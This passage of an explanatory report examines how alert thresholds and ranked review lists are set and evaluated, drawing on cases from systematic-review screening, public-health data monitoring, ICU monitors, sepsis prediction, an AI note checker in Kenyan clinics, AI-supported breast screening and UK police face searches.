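Readers also can't calculate their recall as they go, because nobody knows the total number of relevant documents until someone has read every document (*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*). Some stopping rules therefore use a bend in the curve of relevant documents found, where further reading begins to turn up few new ones. Others use a statistical test, such as the one Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) proposed in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated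 screening in systematic reviews*.

Another approach is to take a random sample before reading the ranked list. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a rule for a sample that contains *r* relevant documents and a recall target of *t*. The team reads down the ranking until it has found this many of them, rounded down:

(*r* − 1) × *t* + 1

If the sample contains 21 relevant documents and the target is 80 percent recall, the team stops once it has found 17 of them. This only estimates recall, and with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. To be 95 percent sure of reaching 80 percent, the team would have to continue until it had found all 21.

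Stopping rules often fail or go unreported. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, published in 2026, tested 15 methods on 81 real sets of documents. Only one reliably met its recall target, and it did so by stopping late, so it saved less work than it could have. In the 2025 survey, 57 of the 96 reviews that let software exclude unread documents did not explain how they decided when to stop.

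### Checking what nobody read

A team that has stopped reading partway down a ranked list may want evidence that little of importance remains. To get it, the team has to sample the unread documents, however carefully it read the top of the list, because two collections could have identical documents above the stopping point and very different numbers of relevant ones below it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* and calculate how many documents to sample.

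Suppose *N*₀ documents are unread and the team wants to show that fewer than *m* of them are relevant. If there were *m*, each randomly chosen document would have a chance of *m*/*N*₀ of being relevant. The chance that a sample of *n* contained none would be about

(1 − *m*/*N*₀)ⁿ

If *m* relevant documents remain among *N*₀ unread ones, the team must sample about *n* = 3 × *N*₀/*m* documents for the chance of finding no relevant ones to be at most 5 percent. With a million unread documents, the team must check about 3,000 to show that fewer than 1,000 relevant ones remain, and nearly 30,000 to show that fewer than 100 do. These numbers apply only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do fundamentally better, even one that uses previous results to choose each document.

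When relevant documents are rare, the ones a team misses can be a large share of all the relevant documents even if they are a small share of the collection. If 1 percent of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that the missed relevant documents make up at most 0.5 percent of the collection, the team may have found only half of the relevant documents.

An audit can also take more work than the original search. After someone has read the top 964 cases in the example, 9,036 remain. To show that fewer than ten of them are targets, an auditor would have to read a sample of about 2,340 and find no targets. The remaining cases include 25 targets, so the sample would probably contain six or seven of them and the audit would correctly fail.

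Some researchers think that a recall target is the wrong goal. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises existing rules because they count relevant documents without considering what each contributes or what the search is for. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose stopping when the documents already read provide enough information for a decision. On reviews of diagnostic tests, their two methods greatly reduced the amount of reading, and the conclusions agreed with the full evidence in most cases. That may be good enough for a quick summary, but a court that has ordered a company to hand over every relevant document wants the documents themselves.

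A reader who weighs the time needed to read a document against the value of finding a relevant one is applying a threshold again. If the scores are calibrated, the reader could stop once the next document is too unlikely to be relevant to be worth the time.

### A public-health system that replaced alerts with a ranking

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, monitors up to 5 million public-health data points a day. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and for faults in the data, such as a sudden jump caused by a change in how hospitals report cases. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group stopped using threshold alerts.

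Reviewers received tens of thousands of alerts a day, and most gave them little reason to keep reading. Grouping the alerts reduced the number but hid important events. Severe and trivial alerts looked the same, and reviewers couldn't tell whether a day of uninteresting alerts meant that all was well or that the thresholds were badly set. The data changed so often that the thresholds needed constant adjustment. Eventually, reviewers stopped using the alerts and searched the data by hand, guided partly by the news.

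The new system scores each data point by how far it departs from the method's prediction, then ranks the data streams. Reviewers start at the top and record important events. Over three months, the researchers added filters, overview maps and a display of how scores had changed.

| | Earlier tools for manual searching | Basic ranked list | Full ranking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of use | 120 weeks | 30 weeks | 3 months |
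| Events recorded per minute, relative to manual searching | 1 | about 10 | 54 |
| Larger patterns recorded across several events | 0 | 2 | More than 2 |

The 54-fold increase is relative to searching charts by hand, because the reviewers had already abandoned the alerts. Joshi and colleagues report it as an improvement over "traditional alert-based methods", but it shows only that a ranked list with good tools was much faster than manual searching. It doesn't show how the list would compare with a well-set alarm.

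Much of the gain must also have come from the interface, practice or changes in the data rather than from ranking, because the full system was five or six times as fast as the basic list, which used the same ranking method. The interface and practice also make the basic list's tenfold gain hard to interpret, especially as reviewers weren't using that list to document events for the people who relied on Delphi's data.

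The researchers registered their measures in advance, which is a strength. But the project had only three reviewers, some of whom helped design the system, and they used the versions one after another with no control group. The reviewers recorded events faster and made no corrections to their records during the three months, but nobody counted the events they missed, so the study doesn't show whether detection improved. The results are good evidence that these reviewers preferred the new system and got more done with it.

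### When does ranking remove the problem?

Ranking works well when staff have a fixed amount of time and finding some of the most important cases is enough, which is close to Delphi's situation. If the volume of data doubles overnight, a fixed threshold may produce twice as many alerts, while a ranked list still begins with the most unusual cases. Nobody has to adjust a threshold to keep the workload manageable. The ranking still needs maintenance, and Delphi typically changed its method about once a month.

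A ranked list does not show whether the right answer is on it. Police running a face search therefore need a minimum score that they have tested on searches for people who are not in the database, and reviewers who are willing to reject every candidate. A lawyer who has to find every relevant document needs a rule for when to stop reading and a check of the unread documents.

Otherwise the reader's time and patience set the threshold. Someone who reads the top 200 cases in the example on a busy day will find about 44 of the 100 targets. On a quiet day, the same person might read 1,500 and find 82, with the same system and settings. A manager can look up an alarm's threshold, but there may be no record of where a reader stopped. Delphi's reviewers could stop whenever they liked, and Joshi and colleagues call the number of rows they would read on a given day "unknown and unknowable".

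If an organisation records how far down the list each person reads and checks a random sample of the rest, it has a threshold it can examine. The sample may have to be large. With 5 million data points a day, someone would have to check about 15,000 unread ones and find none important to show that fewer than 1,000 important ones remained.

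## How do hospitals set and revise alert thresholds?

Hospitals still depend on alerts because a patient whose heart stops can't wait for staff to work through a ranked list. Hospitals have to decide how high a heart rate or risk score can rise before the system alerts staff.

### Bedside monitors

A monitor in an intensive care unit compares a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen with upper and lower limits. It also checks the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, for abnormal rhythms. The manufacturer supplies default limits, the hospital can replace them for a whole unit, and nurses can adjust many of them for a single patient.

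For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds at the University of California, San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signaled six types of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 percent of them false.

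Even true alarms did not always call for action. Of the month's 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment, so about 12 called for action.

Some of the noise came from the hospital's own settings. UCSF's monitors sounded an alarm at a heart rate above 130, while the factory default was 150. The hospital had made some alarms quieter, but it had also added sound to several alerts that the manufacturer had set as silent messages, including the one for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can last for days. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding that alarm only when the rhythm starts and when it ends, so that nurses hear about every new episode without being constantly reminded of one they already know about.

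Other false alarms occurred because the monitors missed heartbeats, a problem that a wider heart-rate limit could not fix. A heartbeat can look weak in one ECG lead and clear in another, and the monitors sometimes failed to count the weak ones. Better use of all the leads could prevent these false alarms.

Manufacturers deliberately choose settings with low specificity, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. They have an obvious reason, since a missed cardiac arrest would count against the device, while ward staff have to deal with the false alarms. Those false alarms can contribute to a death. In a widely reported case in 2010, a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and no staff on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which staff stop noticing or responding to frequent alarms,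 had contributed to the death.

### What happened when wards widened the limits

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a warning about alarms in 2013 and made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. Some hospitals had already begun to change their defaults. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, staff on one ward revised the default limits and learned to tailor them to each patient. *Monitor Alarm Fatigue* (Graham and Cvach, 2010) reported 43 percent fewer critical alarms afterwards. At Boston Medical Center, a pilot ward changed its default heart-rate limits and alarm levels, and audible alarms fell 89 percent, from 87,823 to 9,967 a week (Whalen and colleagues, *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, 2014).

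Those results show that a ward can eliminate most of its alarms by changing settings it already controls. They don't measure patient harm or how many emergencies the new limits missed that the old ones would have caught. One ward has too few emergencies to measure that reliably. Even if staff missed none of 20 emergencies, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent. Both projects also compared a ward with itself at an earlier date, so training and changes in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall in alarms.

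It is also unclear whether cutting alarms by 89 percent improves responses greatly or only modestly. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but they have not established how strong the link is or agreed on how to measure fatigue.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model predicts whether a patient may develop sepsis in the next few hours, whereas bedside monitors mostly report what is happening now. The model's first version became the standard example of a hospital alert that performed badly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using an alert threshold of 6. The table compares these results with those Tuttle and colleagues found for the second version in Boston.

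| | First version, Michigan, threshold 6 | Second version, Boston, threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Stays flagged | 18% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 62% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% |
| PPV | 12% | 14.5% |

The first version flagged nearly one patient in five but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Lowering the threshold would not have solved this problem, because the model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch 62 percent of sepsis cases would also have flagged about 43 percent of patients without sepsis. The second version flagged about 12 percent of patients without sepsis in Boston.

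The second version's PPV was only slightly higher, at 14.5 percent compared with 12 percent, but sepsis was half as common in the Boston data. At Michigan's base rate, the second version's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 26 percent. The comparison is still rough, because the two studies were done in different hospitals and may not have counted sepsis the same way.

Results for the first version also varied, and Michigan's was only one of them. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on the best of these results could have installed a model that did not work for its own patients.

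### The same product in different hospitals

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the main difference is that the first version gave each piece of patient information a fixed weight that was the same at every hospital, while the second combines many small decision trees and learns from each hospital's own records. This is probably one reason hospitals needed such different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

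The hospitals' results still differed after local training. Wong and colleagues found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. On the bell-curve model, catching 60 percent of sepsis cases would mean false alarms for about 15 percent of patients without sepsis at an AUC of 0.82, and about 4 percent at 0.92.

Wong and colleagues conclude that the alert burden remains high. They advise each hospital to test the model locally, plan how staff will handle false positives, and silence some alerts. Because the score updates every 15 minutes, a patient whose score hovers around the threshold could set off the same alert many times in a shift. A hospital can suppress repeats for a few hours after the first alert without raising the threshold for other patients. But a patient may get much worse during those hours, so a sensible rule would let a sharp rise in the score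 trigger a new alert.

The threshold also determines when an alert arrives. If a patient's score climbs steadily, a threshold of 20 produces an alert earlier than one of 30. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in deaths. A hospital that judges thresholds only by whether the model ever flagged the patient will overlook the benefit of earlier alerts. It may also count alerts as successes when a doctor had already suspected sepsis.

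These evaluations measure how well the scores predict sepsis. They do not show whether patients fare better when staff receive the alerts.

### A language model that checks clinicians' notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool sends a clinician's notes to the language model GPT-4o when the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A green response appears as a tick, and a yellow one as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. A red response opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

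An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60 percent of visits. The new version checked every visit, so Penda had to decide which problems justified an interruption. Staff moved the cut-offs by rewriting the model's instructions. They added examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, would produce a red alert. In early tests the tool also gave red alerts for many gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking drastically, so Penda made that cut-off more lenient.

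Clinicians' reactions led to other changes, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The first design had only red alerts, which did not suit moderate concerns, so Penda added the yellow bell. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. After launch, surveys and group discussions helped the team stop the tool from recommending tests that the clinics did not offer.

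Penda then compared clinicians with and without the tool in nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. It randomly assigned about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to receive the tool's advice. For the other half, the tool recorded its advice without showing it to anyone. A panel of 108 doctors judged the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had received the advice.

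| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. In the main period, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57 to 49 percent, and the share with a diagnostic error fell from about 35 to 29 percent.

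In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. At the start, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with at least one red response, both among clinicians who saw the alerts and among those who did not, so seeing them seemed to make little difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them mostly sound, so they worked on how clinicians responded rather than raising the threshold. They made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told each one how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended in red then fell to 20 percent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

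Penda changed the thresholds, the speed and the coaching within a few weeks, and no group worked with a stricter or more lenient version for comparison. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better thresholds.

The doctors' ratings give some evidence about where the cut-offs lay. The table shows how often the doctors found an error in visits that ended with each colour.

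| Final colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

For treatment, about two thirds of the visits that ended in red contained an error, a far higher share than any sepsis alert achieves, partly because treatment errors were so common. The colours also missed many errors, since a third of the visits with a green response for treatment had one. For tests, the responses did not separate good choices from bad ones, so moving the cut-off between red and yellow would not help.

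The error results come from doctors' ratings of written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes could improve the ratings more than it improves the care. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the language model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda also asked patients how they felt eight days later, but only about 38 percent had follow-up data. Of those who answered, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group were not feeling better, a difference chance could easily explain. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. The fall in recorded errors is good evidence that clinicians acted on the advice, but it is unclear how much patients benefited.

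### One radiologist or two?

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the Swedish MASAI trial used scores from a program called Transpara to decide which examinations needed a second reader. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or higher.

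A low score therefore removed only the second reader, so a score that was too low did less harm than an alarm that fails to sound, which often leaves a case unchecked. In the trial's safety analysis, which covered the first 80,000 women, cancers were spread unevenly across the scores in the AI group.

| Score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
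| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how other cut-offs would have changed the number of readings. The procedure reduced readings by 44 percent. Adding a second reader for scores of 8 and 9 would have meant about 6,350 more readings and a reduction of about 37 percent. Limiting second readers to the highest-scoring 1 percent of examinations would have raised the reduction to only about 47 percent. A programme worried about missed cancers could therefore lower the cut-off and keep most of the reduction, though the trial did not test whether a second reader would find many more cancers among the examinations scored 8 or 9.

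The full trial included almost 106,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports cancer detection and workload. The latest report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), gives the other results. An interval cancer is one that screening failed to detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

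| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers in return for the lower workload. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, with a plausible range from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore met its goal but did not show that the procedure prevents interval cancers.

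The higher sensitivity probably came partly from the marks on suspicious areas rather than from the cut-off, which took a second reader away from most images. The visible scores may also have helped. Lång and colleagues hoped the scores would change the radiologists' response criterion. They expected radiologists to become more willing to recall women with high scores for more tests, and less willing to recall women with low ones. They also told radiologists to recall women in the top 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

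Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, because some in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, would never cause harm. Screening detected 68 in situ cancers in the AI group and 45 in the other group, though about half of the increase was in high-grade ones, which are more dangerous. The radiologists were also mostly experienced and worked at a single reading centre, so a programme with less experienced staff might do worse with only one reader.

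In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, a score above the cut-off instead sent the examination to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had found anything suspicious, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A false alarm there takes up a meeting rather than one more reading, which is a reason to set the cut-off higher.

### When the software changes but the threshold doesn't

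An update can also change what a cut-off of 10 means. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 117,709 old Norwegian screening examinations through version 1.7 of Transpara, which MASAI used, and the newer version 2.1.

| Given a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
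| Cancers that radiologists had found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found without its help, but not to more of the cancers they had missed. It also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. A clinic that kept its cut-off at 10 would send slightly more examinations to a second reader. The radiologists' decisions would then determine whether the clinic also recalled more healthy women.

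Even with the same version, the cut-off selected different shares of women in different places. In Norway, 10.1 percent of examinations received a score of 10, compared with 7.2 percent in MASAI's safety analysis. The two programmes used different makes of X-ray machine and invited women of different ages, and either difference could have contributed. A clinic planning its staffing from the Swedish figures might need 40 percent more second readings than it expected.

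### Running silently before launch

A hospital can find many of these differences before any alert reaches staff. In silent or shadow running, the system scores real patients and records the alerts it would have sent. The hospital can try several thresholds on the same records and count the alerts, hits and misses for each. Because nobody sees the alerts, they can't change the outcomes they predict.

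Running alerts silently can't show how people will respond to them. Penda's staff tested AI Consult extensively before launch, but they learned only afterwards, by watching clinicians at work, that many of the tool's responses arrived too late to be useful. The tool slowed down when many clinics used it at once. Penda kept it running silently for half the clinicians, and comparing the two groups showed that the alerts were changing little at first. A hospital that switches every ward from silent running to live alerts on the same day can't make this comparison.

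*ClinGuard*, the proposed framework that calibrates thresholds through silent running and clinicians' judgments, also sets rules about who may change a threshold afterwards. Its example is a confidence cut-off of 0.9 for interpreting free text in a patient's record. If the software's confidence falls below the cut-off, it has to revise its proposed action or send it to a person. Unlike raising an ordinary alarm's threshold, raising this cut-off therefore creates more work for staff.

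The system would reject any threshold outside its permitted range, and a safety board would approve changes within that range. The hospital would record each threshold's value, the reasons for it, the cases that clinicians judged, who approved it and when it was last calibrated. Before a new rule could block anything, it would have to pass three sets of test cases: some it must catch, some it must let through and some where it must report that there is too little information. Staff would also run each change against stored cases. They would review every action that the new version newly blocked, and a named person would have to approve any that it newly allowed.

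The system is a proposal, with no results from live care. Its developers planted five kinds of fault in proposed actions, such as an invented policy number or outdated patient information. The checks caught 91 percent of the faults in tests with artificial patient records and 87 percent in tests with records from real hospital patients. But no proposed action in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms. The tests therefore give little idea of how often the system would interrupt work that staff had done correctly.

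Duke University plans a trial in which hospital units would switch from usual care at randomly chosen times, first to running the system silently and then to requiring human approval for each of its outgoing actions. The main outcomes will be how long patients wait for a place in a nursing facility and how much work staff have to redo. Near misses are a secondary outcome, so a trial large enough to show faster placement may still be too small to show whether the thresholds are safe.

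## What makes police, platforms and AI companies move a threshold?

Errors in the flagging systems used by police forces, online platforms and AI companies mostly harm outsiders, who may never learn that a system flagged them or failed to flag somebody else. In hospitals, by contrast, the staff who ask for a change to an alert threshold usually work on the same wards as the patients it affects. British police chiefs raised the threshold of a national face-search system in 2024 and lowered it again soon afterwards, so the case shows pressures in both directions.

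### The Police National Database at different thresholds

British police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database (PND), which includes about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they have detained. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 face searches a month. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, and an algorithm made by Cognitec looks for custody images with a similarity score above a threshold.

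The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this algorithm for the Home Office. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes how researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The collection contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914, where any result was a false positive.

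With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but searches for absent people also returned strangers. The table shows the results at different thresholds.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
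| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the collection returned a stranger about one time in ten, while a search for a White woman did so about one time in 1,000. This is the source of the widely repeated claim that the system misidentifies Black women almost 100 times as often. The ratio is very imprecise, because the figure for White women probably represents a single false positive in roughly 800 searches. It also depends on the threshold. At 0.7, the ratio is below five, but the absolute gap is much wider, with rates of 71.6 percent for Black women and 14.9 percent for White women. The difference between White subjects and the others is too large to be due to chance.

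A threshold of 0.9 removed every false positive, and so the disparity in false positives, but it created a new disparity in missed matches. The algorithm still found 97.9 percent of Asian subjects, compared with 91.3 percent of White subjects, 86.9 percent of Black subjects and only 83 percent of Black men.

The 0.85 row deserves more attention than it has had. On photographs like these, that threshold loses few true matches compared with 0.8 and allows few extra false positives compared with 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 would lose 16 true matches in every 1,000 searches whose target is present, and prevent 25 false positives in every 1,000 whose target is absent. Raising it again to 0.9 would lose another 55 true matches and prevent about two more false positives.

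### Who ends up on the list?

A false positive harms someone other than the person in the CCTV picture. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the risk falls on people whose photographs are in the database, since one of them may become a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person searched for.

The laboratory estimated that if the mix of people searched for matched the mix of people arrested, about 13 percent of searches for absent people would return somebody at a threshold of 0.7. The table compares each group's share of arrests, calculated from the laboratory's figures, with its share of the strangers who came first on those lists.

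| Group | Share of arrests | Share of first-placed strangers |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women have by far the highest rate of false positives per search, but Asian men would make up a much larger share of the people wrongly listed, because police search for many more men. A force that looked only at error rates could overlook Asian men.

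The real database differs from the test collection in ways that could change these figures. It is about 100 times as large, so each search has more chances to turn up a look-alike, and the total number of false positives at each threshold would be larger. If its images were divided among demographic groups in the same proportions as arrests, it would hold about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test collection did, but more than 400 times as many of White men. False positives would then rise most for White men, and the relative gap between the groups could be smaller than in the laboratory.

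### Up, then down again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold after the laboratory's early results. According to the council's documents, this greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision.

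Accounts differ on the dates. Wilding and Boffey write that chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the reversal came the month after the increase. According to the police inspectorate's later review, as summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the council told chief constables about the new threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later the same month. Both accounts could be right if the council decided on the increase in October but told chief constables in November. Either way, the higher threshold was in force too briefly for anyone to learn much about its effect on solving crimes.

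At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56 to 14 percent means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. Officers would have noticed that at once, but they couldn't see how many of the lost results had contained the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 percent of true matches, which would suggest that most of the lost results were false. But CCTV images are often much poorer than the laboratory's photographs, so many correct matches may also have scored below the new threshold. The police could have found out whether they were losing mostly false matches or many correct ones by following up a sample of the candidates that the higher threshold removed.

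The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold is now. The Home Office has disclosed that, at the setting police use, the algorithm found over 99 percent of true matches in the tests. This suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, since the algorithm found 97.4 percent at 0.85. At 0.8 or lower, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else.

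### The forces' case for the lower setting

The council's documents record police complaints that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The forces had a reasonable argument. A missed match can leave a violent offender free, while a false match, in principle, only requires an officer to look at two faces and reject the candidate. According to the Home Office, a trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence before acting. Police treat the result as intelligence, which means it can start an inquiry but can't prove who someone is.

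The same reasoning justifies a low threshold for any alarm whose flags a person will check. If the operator and the investigator reject most false candidates with little effort, each false positive does little harm, so the best threshold is lower.

Police also have other ways to identify a suspect when software misses a match, which weakens the argument somewhat. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports figures that Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained through a freedom of information request. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Software accounted for 2,126 of those identifications, and people made the rest. Neville founded a police unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, so he has an interest in the comparison, and the figures don't show whether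 people could have identified the suspects that the software found.

### What the inspectors found

The case for the lower threshold therefore depends on the checks. At the Home Secretary's request, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, reviewed how forces use face searches and published its findings in November 2026. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, which announced the review, calls the technology valuable when police use it appropriately. It also warns that some less experienced investigators did not understand they had to corroborate a possible match through further inquiries.

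According to Biometric Update's summary, nearly two thirds of the 779 PND users in a Home Office survey could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. About a third of officers wrongly thought that a match met the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or weren't sure. Only 13 percent of eligible users responded, and they may not be typical. But the inspectors independently found investigators who acted on matches without corroborating them. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action.

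Forces also have to audit at least 1 percent of their search records, which could reveal such mistakes. LBC gives the results for the 43 forces in England and Wales:

| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

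Only 12 forces could show that they had done the minimum. Some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have carried out audits, but the council could not have known the results.

These gaps make the lack of known harm hard to interpret. According to the council's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a PND face search by November 2025. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. A force that doesn't record why it suspected someone would have trouble noticing such an arrest. The association of elected police and crime commissioners says the absence of known harm appeared to be "more by luck than design", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

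A false match can lead to an arrest. The New Statesman describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to CCTV footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he said he had never visited. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns for limits on face recognition, reports that police held him for nine hours. The harm to him far outweighed the minute an officer might have spent rejecting the match.

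The police chiefs' case for the lower threshold relied on safeguards that many forces could not show were working. This weakens their case but does not prove that the higher threshold was right. The chiefs could have kept the higher threshold until the training and audits were in place, or tried a setting in between.

The Home Office's main response is a different algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. It planned to begin operational tests in early 2026, and LBC reported that trials were still under way when HMICFRS published its findings. The inspectorate wants a new national system by December 2027. A better algorithm would make the threshold easier to choose, but someone will still have to choose it, and the forces will still prefer more leads to fewer.

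### Cameras that scan a crowd

Police also use face recognition live. Cameras scan passers-by, software compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people, and an alert may lead an officer to stop someone within seconds. The Metropolitan Police in London use a threshold of 0.64. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, this is the setting the National Physical Laboratory recommends for operations. The force previously used 0.6, which ID Tech Wire describes as the default for NeoFace, the software the force buys from the Japanese company NEC.

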